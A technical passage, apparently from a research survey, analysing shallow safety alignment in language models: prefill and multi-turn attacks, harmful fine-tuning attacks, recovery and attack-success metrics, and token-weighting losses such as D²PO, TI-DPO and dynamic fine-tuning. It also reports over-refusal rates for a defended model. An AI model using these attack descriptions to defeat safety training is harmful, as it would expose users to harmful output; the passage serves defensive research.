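Both models only score the same text, so this takes two forward passes per response. The result depends heavily on which text is used. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, which is the right choice for studying prefilled replies. A curve over refusals covers contexts that the aligned model usually reaches by itself and can look quite different.

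An average by position also mixes the effect of position with the effect of particular words. If refusals tend to have "however" around position 30, a change in how the model predicts that word looks like a change at depth 30. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures the divergence between a model and a copy of the base model that has extra context in its prompt, over the first 512 positions of 500 replies to harmful prompts. To separate the token's effect from that of position, the paper takes the average divergence for each token type that occurs at least 15 times and subtracts the average for the positions where it occurs. A study of token weights could use the same subtraction to tell whether a position-based weighting changed predictions at late positions in general or only for a few common words.

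Even with this correction, the KL curve gives only the size of a change. The remaining measurements test whether the change made the model safer.

### Recovery and attack success by depth

Young recommends measuring the recovery probability at several positions of a harmful reply, as the total probability of a set $R$ of tokens that begin a refusal:

$$r_t = \pi_\theta\bigl(y_t \in R \mid x, y^{\text{harmful}}_{<t}\bigr)$$

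One forward pass over a harmful answer gives this value at every depth. But it is an imperfect measure of refusal, because "I" can begin "I would start with" as easily as "I can't", and a model may finish its harmful sentence before it refuses.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, define recovery over the whole continuation instead. If $w$ is the harmful text so far, $r(x, w)$ is the probability that the finished response refuses the request. This version obeys

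$$r(x, w) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, w)\; r(x, w \oplus v)$$

where $w \oplus v$ is the text with token $v$ added. Young's next-token version matches it only if the tokens in $R$ nearly always lead to a refusal and the others hardly ever do.

Measuring the whole continuation requires sampling. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 59 harmful answers that an undefended Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had written to 30 requests, and kept only answers without any hedging in their first 300 characters. They cut each one after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens and drew eight continuations from every model tested. Sixteen tokens is a short range, given that some models fail only after a hundred. Thirty requests is also too small a sample to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

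The training loss cannot replace this measurement. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that if next-token distributions in different contexts can vary independently, two models can have the same loss on refusals even though one always recovers from a given harmful opening and the other never does. Real networks share parameters across contexts, so training may not be able to produce both models in practice, but the loss alone does not distinguish them.

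To get the attack success rate after $n$ prefilled tokens, a judge, usually another language model, scores the same samples for harm. Some responses neither comply nor refuse, so this rate and the recovery probability need not sum to one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared their own method with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on attacked prompts with a refusal as the target and also penalises harmful answers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after eight prefilled tokens, the DAT model complied 9% of the time, refused explicitly 16% of the time, and did neither the rest of the time. The refusals it lost to prefilling were mostly replaced by broken output, such as loops or replies that stopped after a few words. Their own model also complied 9% of the time but refused explicitly only 6% of the time. Attack success alone makes the two models look equal and doesn't show what either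 one writes.

Classifiers also make mistakes near the threshold. One continuation followed "Sure, here is a blog post explaining" with an argument that gambling addicts should never take payday loans. The judge scored it just above the threshold, so it counted as harmful.

A test of alignment depth should insert harmful text partway through the reply as well as at the start, because testing only the start misses some failures. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after harmful openings. Attacks with a 25-token harmful opening then succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but inserting the same length of harmful text partway through a refusal succeeded 18.4% of the time.

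Researchers should also report recovery for each request separately. Sampling several continuations per prefix would show whether the outcome for each request is already certain after forty harmful tokens, which the previous section left open. If it is, then with eight samples per prefix, nearly every prefix will give either eight harmful continuations or none.

A model with low recovery may still detect the harm. Partway through a harmful reply, Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, then examined the model's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its predictions. The states at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text better as the reply grew longer, while the signal at the reply's ordinary tokens was much weaker. None of the five measurements would detect this signal. It matters for the choice of remedy because training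 may only need to make the output depend on a signal the model already has.

### Why a flat KL curve can mislead

Young's main theory gives each position its own parameters, but real transformers share them across positions. In an appendix, Young works out what sharing parameters changes.

Let $G_t$ be the gradient of expected harm from position $t$, and let $F_t$ be the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how quickly the distribution at position $t$ changes as the parameters move. Near the base model, a parameter change $\Delta\theta$ produces a divergence of

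$$D_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F_t\,\Delta\theta$$

If $\lambda$ is the weight on harm and is small, the optimal change with shared parameters is

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\lambda \Bigl(\sum_s F_s\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_s G_s$$

The gradients from all positions combine into a single parameter change that affects every position, so the divergence at position $t$ can be positive even if $G_t$ is zero.

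Consider two positions and one parameter, with $F_1 = F_2 = 1$, $G_1 = 1$ and $G_2 = 0$. If each position had its own copy of the parameter, the first copy would change by $-\lambda$ and the second would not change, giving divergences of $\lambda^2/2$ and 0. With one shared parameter, the change is $-\lambda/2$ and the divergence is $\lambda^2/8$ at both positions. The KL curve is therefore flat, even though the entire gradient came from the first position.

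Young predicts that late in a harmful reply, such models will have a KL divergence above zero but a recovery probability still near the base model's. A flatter KL curve therefore doesn't prove deeper alignment.

The claim about KL follows from the algebra, but the claim about recovery is less certain. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon, the change in the distribution is uncorrelated with expected harm. This is true almost by definition, since expected harm is constant there and a constant is uncorrelated with everything. The result doesn't determine what happens to the probability of "Sorry" or "I can't". Safety training makes such words more likely at the start of the reply, and the same parameters may well make them more likely at position 30 too, unless the network has learned to tie these words to the start of a turn. Finding out requires measuring their probabilities at later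 positions.

The measurement compares a model trained only on ordinary refusals with its base model on a set of harmful answers. At several depths, such as 0, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, it takes the KL divergence between the two models and the recovery probability of each. Both measures must use the same harmful prefixes, because Young's divergence averages over text that the model writes itself, which for an aligned model is mostly refusals. If the late divergence is positive and recovery matches the base model's, the prediction holds. If the late divergence is positive and recovery is higher than the base model's, either the shared parameters carried useful behaviour to late positions or the training reached those positions directly. A late divergence near zero would favour the simpler theory with separate parameters.

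No published study appears to report both curves on the same prefixes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* provides partial evidence because it both tests prefilled replies and measures the suppression of unsafe tokens by position. Averaged over its three models, the prefill attack succeeded 86% of the time without safety training, 45% after standard DPO and 23% after the staged method, which nearly tripled suppression at positions 20 to 100. In this case, more change at late positions came with more safety. But the paper reports attack success rather than recovery and does not break it down by depth. DPO on harmful rejected responses also trains those late positions directly, whereas Young's prediction is about change that occurs there by accident.

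With DAT, however, a far larger change to the distribution came with less recovery. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, DAT lowered the log-probability of harmful answers by an average of 105.8 per token over their first 16 tokens, while the method of Akhondzadeh and colleagues lowered it by 0.83. Yet DAT's explicit refusals disappeared within eight prefilled tokens, while the other model kept a substantial share of its own. This isn't quite the case Young describes, because DAT's change did affect safety. The model rarely complied, mostly because its output was broken.

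### ShallowDefend and the decision token

In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* reported a model in which the divergence had moved. The paper studies attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. A system prompt tells the model to write two labelled lines before every reply, one assessing the user's intent and the other committing to COMPLY or REFUSE. Reinforcement learning then rewards the final turn if the label matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows. A second version has a classifier score the reply itself and also lets the model choose a safe redirection.

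The table shows results for the version that checks the label. The safe rate is an average over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| With the prompt only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
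| With prompt and training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

One variant selects tokens by giving every token of the reply a weight of zero and training only on the assessment and the decision. On Llama, this made the model more robust than training on the full turn did, but also somewhat more prone to over-refusal. Changing the decision was enough to change the reply. Removing the decision line from the format reduced safety on every test set, and against human-written attacks safety fell below that of the original model.

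The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions peaks near the marked decision position instead of at the opening, but this is indirect evidence about the decision itself. All the models scored the original model's reply, which contains neither an assessment nor a decision. The marked position is where the decision falls in the models' own output. So the curve shows that training changed predictions most at roughly that distance into a reply.

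Interventions give better evidence. On 104 held-out attacks, the researchers overwrote the model's REFUSE or COMPLY decision and let it write only the reply. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained version safe every time. When they forced COMPLY, the untrained version's safety fell sharply but the trained ones stayed far safer, so training had changed more than the decision. The researchers then forced REFUSE but followed it with the start of a harmful reply. The untrained versions lost most of their safety within a handful of tokens. The trained Llama model held up well at first and declined gradually. The trained Qwen model did little better than its untrained version, and the gap closed as the prefill grew longer.

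The untrained version also shows that KL curves can be a misleading measure of lasting safety. With the special prompt, it differed from the original model throughout the scored reply, yet its protection was shallow. This does not test Young's account of shared parameters, because only the prompt had changed.

*ShallowDefend* argues that concentration is acceptable if it is in the right place. If a short span determines the rest of the response, training has the most leverage there, and an explicit decision in that span is better than an implicit refusal phrase because a simple rule can check it. The paper concedes that an attacker who can write far enough into the model's reply will still succeed, and it excludes such attackers from its threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a service that lets users write only their own messages, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, where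 anyone can prefill a reply. The Qwen results suggest that the training adds little in that setting once the attacker gets past the decision.

### Reading the measurements together

The table assumes that all measurements use the same harmful replies, except the gradients, which come from the training data. It doesn't cover the case where attack success drops but recovery stays at the base model's level. This can happen when training breaks the model's output, so someone needs to read the continuations.

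| Reading | Gradients | KL divergence from the base model | Recovery probability | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal spread | Effective token count rises, and late tokens supply more of the gradient | Higher at late positions as well as early ones | Above the base model's at every tested depth | Low at every tested depth |
| Signal moved | Count stays about the same, but different tokens supply the gradient | Peaks at a new position and is low elsewhere | Above the base model's mainly near the new peak | Low near the new peak and higher beyond it |
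| Change without safety effect | Any pattern | Above zero at late positions | Same as the base model's at late positions | Close to the base model's at long prefills |

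## Weights set by position or by the model's own confidence

The token weights that take the least compute depend on a token's position in the response or the probability the model assigns to it. Both are already available during training, so no second model is needed to identify which tokens matter. Most published rules of this kind come from work on chat quality or mathematics, and several of them concentrate the gradient further or move it to a different small group of tokens.

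### Decay from the first token

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, proposed D²PO, a version of DPO in which each token's log-ratio counts slightly less than the one before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{PO}} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\,\delta^w_t - \beta \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\,\delta^l_t\Bigr)$$

As in the DPO loss, $\delta^w_t$ and $\delta^l_t$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected tokens. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives plain DPO. The best value tested was 0.98. At that value, the weight halves about every 34 tokens, and the hundredth token has 13 to 14% of the first token's weight. The weights in a response then add up to at most 50, which limits how much a long response can contribute through length alone. Plain DPO has no such limit and tends to produce models that write too much.

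Shao and colleagues' argument for decay starts from the familiar curve of KL divergence by token position. They compared three instruction-tuned models with versions further trained by DPO and found that the divergence was largest at the early tokens. They also found that the probability of later tokens reached about 0.9, and concluded that there was more to gain from the early ones. Qi and colleagues had treated a similar curve as a symptom of weak safety training, but Shao and colleagues took it as a reason to weight training further toward the early tokens.

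This worked on chat benchmarks. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with a baseline answer and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Each model trained on pairs of its own responses.

| Model | DPO | D²PO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 53.4% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 53.3% | 62.1% |

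Human evaluators agreed with the judge. In 200 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, they preferred the D²PO answer 116 times and the DPO answer 48 times, with the rest tied.

The shape of the decay also affected the results. On Gemma, a sharp cut-off after the opening scored 54.7% and a linear decline 54.5%, both barely above plain DPO. A power-law decay, which leaves more weight on late tokens than exponential decay, reached 57.7%. It also beat exponential decay by 71.2% to 66.4% on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts. So even on these benchmarks, putting more weight on the opening is not always better.

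Shao and colleagues also tried values of $\gamma$ slightly above 1, which give later tokens more weight, and the results were worse than with plain DPO. This is an extreme test because the weights grow exponentially with position. At $\gamma = 1.01$, the 500th token would have more than 140 times the weight of the first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a modest increase in the weight of later tokens.

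Decay concentrates the gradient even more on the start of the 325-token refusal used earlier, in which only the first two tokens were surprising. With equal weights, the effective token count was about 16 and those two tokens supplied 34% of the summed gradient norm. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the calculated count falls to 3.2 and their share rises to 78%.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for decay. Let $H$ be the number of tokens, $R$ the largest possible reward per token, and $G = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$ the total weight. Let $D$ be the average distance between the next-token distributions of the trained model and an optimal one. The shortfall in total reward is then at most

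$$2R\left[(H - G) + G^2 D\right]$$

As $\gamma$ rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so Shao and colleagues conclude that the best value is between 0 and 1. That doesn't quite follow, because the best value can be 1 itself. If $D$ is fixed, the bound is smallest at $G = 1/(2D)$, and when $D$ is below $1/(2H)$ the best choice is $\gamma = 1$, which is plain DPO.

A bigger limitation for safety is that the bound's $D$ is an average over prefixes that the optimal model would write. An optimal safe model does not write the first half of a bomb recipe, so the bound does not cover what the trained model does after such a prefix.

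### Why half a response can be enough

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, went further and cut off the end of every response in the training data, which selects tokens by position. They trained reward models, which score responses, on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
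|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |

DPO gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each response. Training on only the first quarter gave no gain.

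Some category scores fell in ways the overall scores don't show. On the Skywork data, cutting responses to 40% of their length raised the reasoning score from 70.4% to 81.0%, but lowered the chat score from 80.7% to 70.4% and the safety score from 82.2% to 79.5%. The large gain on RLHFlow also came from reasoning. The safety score rose on UltraFeedback, so truncation has no consistent effect on safety.

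"Shallow" also has a looser meaning here than in the safety literature. The first 40% of a 325-token response is 130 tokens, far more than the handful that dominate safety training. The pattern held for human-written responses too, so it is not specific to text from language models.

These results don't conflict with the evidence that shallow alignment is dangerous, because matching preference labels and staying safe from any point in a response are different goals. A label records which of two finished responses a judge preferred, and the openings are often enough to predict that choice. On a normal prompt, the trained model writes its own opening, and a better opening tends to lead to a better answer, so concentrating the training signal there can improve the whole response.

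A prefilled reply breaks that connection because the attacker writes the opening, so the model's ability to choose one no longer helps. Safety then depends on the next-token distribution after the harmful text, where decay and truncation remove training signal. If the rejected response in a DPO pair is a 200-token harmful answer, plain DPO lowers the probability of harmful tokens at every position. D²PO with $\gamma = 0.98$ gives the last token a weight of about 0.02, and truncation to 40% removes the last 120 tokens.

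AlpacaEval lets the model write its own opening, so it can't detect whether the model has become worse at stopping partway through a harmful reply. Such a model could still win more comparisons. Qi, Qiu and colleagues themselves warn that training on truncated data is shallow alignment, which may improve metrics while moving the model further from human values.

### Holding the first tokens in place

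There is one safety problem for which extra attention to the opening makes sense. When someone fine-tunes an aligned model on new data, the largest changes occur at the first few tokens, and the model can lose its refusals within a few steps. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that restrains those changes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

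It needs a fixed copy of the aligned model, as DPO does, but no separate model to judge the tokens. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the restraint at each position. Differentiating the loss gives the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight. If $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model, that weight is

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

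At the start of training, $\rho_t = 1$, so every weight is one. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely, its weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall sooner. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

| Increase in the token's probability | Weight at $\beta_t = 0.5$ | Weight at $\beta_t = 2$ | Weight at $\beta_t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
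| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

They then attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. Ordinary SFT raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%, while the constrained loss limited it to 4.6%. A second attack trained the model to present itself as absolutely obedient, and the constraint reduced its success rate from 79.5% to 8.1%. Fine-tuning on harmless data still worked with the constraint, although accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without it.

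Comparisons with a single $\beta$ at every position support treating the opening differently. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ gave almost no protection against the harmful examples, with an attack success rate of 86.2%. Setting $\beta = 2$ reduced that rate to 0.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%. With $\beta = 0.5$, attacks succeeded somewhat more often than under the position-dependent setting, and GSM8K accuracy was a little lower.

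Part of the protection came from warming up the learning rate. All weights begin at one, so the first steps of training, which do the most damage, are unrestrained. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this warm-up, the harmful-examples attack succeeded 29.1% of the time despite the constraint. On the harmless dialogue-summary task, warm-up alone reduced harmful outputs from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constraint reduced them only slightly further, to 3.2%. The constraint was still essential against deliberate attacks, because with warm-up alone the harmful-examples attack succeeded 89.4% of the time.

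This loss protects a model's existing alignment but does not deepen it. As the weights on the first tokens fall, the fine-tuning gradient may spread more evenly over the response, but that gradient comes from the attacker's data. A high effective token count improves safety only when the training examples demonstrate safe behavior.

### A bell curve over the middle

One published rule does move weight away from the opening. TI-DPO, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, multiplies each log-ratio in DPO by a mixture of two scores:

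$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_s I_s} + (1-\lambda)\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu}{s}\right)^2\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{T-1}{2},\quad s = \frac{T}{4}$$

The second part is a bell curve centred on the middle of the response, where it is about seven times as high as at either end. Yang, Lin and colleagues chose it to offset language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long text.

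The first part, $I_t$, measures gradient sensitivity, which is how much the highest logit at the end of the response would change if the internal vector representing token $t$ changed slightly. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. But the scores measure influence on the model's most confident prediction at the end, which need not relate to preference or harm. For example, a token could strongly affect whether the response ends with a full stop but have no bearing on whether the response is safe.

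The two parts also need a common scale. The sensitivity scores add up to one over the whole response, while the bell curve as written peaks at one. In a response of several hundred tokens, the curve would far outweigh the sensitivity scores unless it were also normalised.

Averaged over six benchmarks and three base models, TI-DPO scored 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO. It also includes an extra loss term that pulls the model's own output towards the preferred response, so the weights can't take credit for the whole difference. An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct changed one part at a time:

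| Version | General score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.4 | 86.8 |
| Without the bell curve | 64.5 | 82.5 |
| Equal weights | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| Random weights | 63.7 | 78.0 |

The full method beat random weights, the stricter control, and the bell curve accounted for part of the gain. This weakens the case that preference training always benefits from more weight on the opening. It doesn't show that the model became safer from any point in a response, since the benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness and instruction-following.

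On the 325-token refusal, the bell curve alone would spread the gradient over more tokens, raising the effective token count from 16 to about 112 and reducing the first two tokens' share from 34% to 11%. Most of the added weight would still fall on tokens that continue a refusal.

### Weights from the model's own probability

A rule based on position gives the fifth token the same weight whether it is surprising or obvious. The alternative is to make the weight a function $f(p)$ of the probability $p$ that the model currently gives the example's token. If training treats the weight as a constant during each step, it simply multiplies the logit gradient, whose L1 norm was $2(1-p)$:

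$$\|f(p)\,(\mathbf{p} - e_k)\|_1 = 2f(p)(1-p)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the vector of all next-token probabilities, and $e_k$ is the one-hot target. The choice of $f$ determines which tokens get the largest push:

- **Plain cross-entropy** sets $f(p) = 1$. The push is largest for the least expected tokens.
- **Focal weights** set $f(p) = (1-p)^a$ for some positive $a$. They come from a loss designed for classification problems with rare categories, and put even more emphasis on unexpected tokens.
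- **Weights equal to $p$** reduce the push on unexpected tokens. The norm becomes $2p(1-p)$, which is largest at a probability of one half and close to zero at both extremes.
- **Inverse-norm weights** set $f(p) = 1/(1-p)$, up to a constant. Every token then has the same norm.

The next table applies these rules and two position rules to "I cannot help with that.", whose six tokens had probabilities of 0.02, 0.30, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. The decay is 0.9 per token because 0.98 would hardly change the weights in such a short response.

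| Weighting | Share of "I" | Share of "cannot" | Share of the other four | Effective token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 52% | 37% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Decay of 0.9 per token | 56% | 36% | 8% | 2.25 |
| Bell curve | 29% | 51% | 20% | 2.75 |
| Focal, $a = 2$ | 73% | 27% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Weight equal to $p$ | 5% | 52% | 43% | 3.0 |
| Inverse norm | 17% | 17% | 67% | 6.0 |

Weights equal to $p$ mostly shift the concentration to a different token. The largest share stays at 52% but moves from "I" under plain cross-entropy to "cannot" under the new weights. The effective token count rises only from 2.4 to 3.0. The total push also shrinks to about a fifth, although a higher learning rate could make up for that.

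The original focal loss differs slightly from the version in the table because it lets the gradient flow through the weight. This adds a term to the gradient, which *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives. In this example, the term doubles the gradient on "cannot", but the effective count is still only 1.9.

Other rules can change the concentration more. *GFT* (2026) gives a token a weight of $p$ below a threshold and a weight of 1 above it, to keep very unlikely tokens from destabilising training. With a threshold of 0.2, "cannot" would supply 77% of the summed norm and the effective count would fall to 1.6. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) instead gives the most weight to tokens in a middle range, defined by gaps between logits rather than by probabilities.

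### Dynamic fine-tuning and unfamiliar answers

Weighting by $p$ is the rule behind dynamic fine-tuning, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed. They arrived at it by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. For a single token, the direction in which SFT moves the parameters equals

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[v = y_t]}{\pi_\theta(v)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\right]$$

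where every probability is conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The model samples a token $v$ and gets a reward only if it matches the example. Dividing by the token's probability makes the reward for a match very large when that token is unlikely. Multiplying the loss by the same probability cancels the division, so every match earns a reward of one.

The rewriting presents SFT as learning from the model's own output only for the next token. As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out, the prefixes still come from the training examples, so reweighting ordinary refusals adds no harmful prefixes.

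Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Ordinary SFT raised its average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, and dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6%. Weighting by the probability of the whole response, instead of each token's own probability, gave 15.8%, because the whole-response probability is so small that the model learns almost nothing.

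Dynamic fine-tuning lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real search queries, from 31.2% to 30.1%, while SFT raised it to 36.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that the weights reinforce what the model already predicts, which doesn't help when it needs to learn something new.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* tested this explanation across tasks with different starting probabilities. Its loss, $-p$ instead of $-\log p$, has the same gradient as dynamic fine-tuning.

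| Task | Average token probability before training | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.8 | $-p$ |
| Medical reasoning | about 0.5 | little difference |
| Puzzles with letters drawn from text characters | about 0.01 | $-\log p$ |

Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles when trained with the ordinary loss and none when trained with $-p$. Training with $-p$ also made its answers less similar to the correct ones than they were before training.

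Refusals don't fit neatly into any of these rows. A base model may give their tokens a moderate or high average probability, but it gives the opening a very low one, and the opening is the part the model most needs to learn. Weighting by $p$ downweights the opening as if it were noise in a maths solution, so most of the remaining gradient trains the model to continue a refusal that it rarely begins.

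The delay can be long. In a simplified model with two possible tokens, where gradient descent adjusts the logits directly in small steps, raising the probability of "I" from 0.02 to 0.5 takes about 12 times as long with a weight of $p$ as with a weight of one. If "I" starts at 0.0001, as in the earlier example of a refusal after "Sure, here is", it takes about 980 times as long. A weight that suppresses unlikely tokens therefore suits examples that train a model to break off a harmful reply poorly, because the first refusal token in these examples is unlikely by design.

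*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same effect as a change of target. Ordinary SFT pushes the example's token towards a probability of 1. With a weight of $p$, each step has the same gradient as a step towards $2p - p^2$. This target is 0.99 for "help", which has a probability of 0.90, and just under 0.04 for "I", which has a probability of 0.02.

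Later methods refine the weight but don't necessarily solve this problem. *PriFT* (2026) lists several, including one that adds a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model and another that weights tokens by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A base model that is nearly certain to answer a harmful request with "Sure" has low entropy at that position. An entropy weight would then reduce the push towards the "I" that begins a refusal more than the push at positions where the model is only choosing between "help" and "assist".

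### What equal gradients cost

Only inverse-norm weights make all six tokens contribute equally, by giving the final full stop 98 times the weight of "I". If the model's probability for the full stop rose only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.999, that ratio would increase tenfold, to 980. The larger weight would also magnify any error in the full stop's small gradient.

The weights also change what the model learns. According to the general formula in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, a loss $L(p)$ has the same gradient as weighted cross-entropy with $f(p) = -p\,L'(p)$. Working backwards from $f(p) = 1/(1-p)$ gives

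$$L(p) = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the negative log-odds of the token. Cross-entropy approaches zero as the token becomes certain, but this loss falls without limit, so training can keep raising the full stop's logit even when its probability is 0.999999.

The same problem appears when several continuations are acceptable. Suppose the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" 60% of the time and "assist" 40%, and the model chooses only between these two. Let $q = 0.6$ be the share of "help" in the data and $p$ its probability under the model. The average push on its logit is

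$$q\,f(p)(1-p) - (1-q)\,f(1-p)\,p$$

With equal weights, this simplifies to $q - p$, so the push disappears when the model matches the data. With inverse-norm weights, it is $2q - 1 = 0.2$ at every value of $p$, so training keeps pushing towards "help" indefinitely. A weight of $p$ gives $(2q-1)p(1-p)$, which also favours the more common word until the other's probability is close to zero. Focal weights with $a = 2$ instead pull the model towards an even split, and it settles near 53:47 rather than the data's 60:40.

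This may help explain another result from Wu and colleagues. After dynamic fine-tuning, token probabilities on the training data had moved towards either 0 or 1, and the least likely tokens were often commas or common words such as "the". Such tokens often have several acceptable alternatives. Losing some variety in the wording of a refusal is probably harmless. It would matter more if the training data contained both refusals and careful partial answers to similar requests, because the model could stop producing the less common kind.

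Capping the weights limits these problems but makes the gradient norms less even. If no token in the six-token refusal may have more than ten times the weight of "I", the effective count is 4.6 instead of 6. The first three tokens then have equal gradient norms, while the last three reach the cap and have gradients ten times their unweighted size.

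## Estimated token weights in direct preference optimisation

A token's position and probability are poor guides to why one response beat another. Several versions of DPO therefore estimate each token's importance from other signals, such as the disagreement between two models or a judge model's attention, and use the estimate to weight the token's log-ratio. This is meant to improve credit assignment by training hardest on the tokens that made a response better or worse, which can work against spreading alignment across a response. In the TI-DPO paper, for example, Yang and colleagues argue that importance weights limit KL divergence on tokens that don't affect the reward, which allows more divergence on the few critical tokens.

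### The gradient of weighted DPO

Give the tokens of the chosen response weights $w_t$ and those of the rejected response weights $v_t$, and let $\delta_t$ again be a token's log-ratio. The weighted margin and the loss are

$$m = \beta\Bigl(\sum_t w_t\,\delta^w_t - \sum_t v_t\,\delta^l_t\Bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so

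$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Bigl[\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \sum_t v_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\Bigr]$$

As in plain DPO, a single factor, here $\sigma(-m)$, scales the gradient of every token in the pair. At any one step, the weights only determine how the scaled gradient is divided among the tokens. But the margin $m$ also depends on the weights, so they affect how quickly the factor shrinks during training.

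This example uses a short pair partway through training, with invented probabilities and $\beta = 0.5$. The chosen response is "I cannot help" and the rejected response is "Sure here is". The push on a token is the L1 norm of the gradient at the logits, which equals $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ times the token's weight times $2(1-p)$. The rising weights are 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 in both responses, so they average one.

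| Token | Reference probability | Current probability | Log-ratio | Push, equal weights | Push, rising weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| cannot | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| here | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.019 |

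With equal weights, the margin is 2.54 and the shared factor is 0.073. "I" and "Sure" account for nearly all of that margin. The rising weights reduce those two tokens' contribution, so the margin drops to 1.07 and the factor rises to 0.255. The two opening tokens get about the same push as before despite their low weight, while the later tokens get four to five times as much as before. The opening tokens' share of the total therefore falls from 68% to 34%. The effective token count rises only from 3.6 to 4.3 because "cannot" supplies 39% of the total.

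### Why the scale of the weights matters

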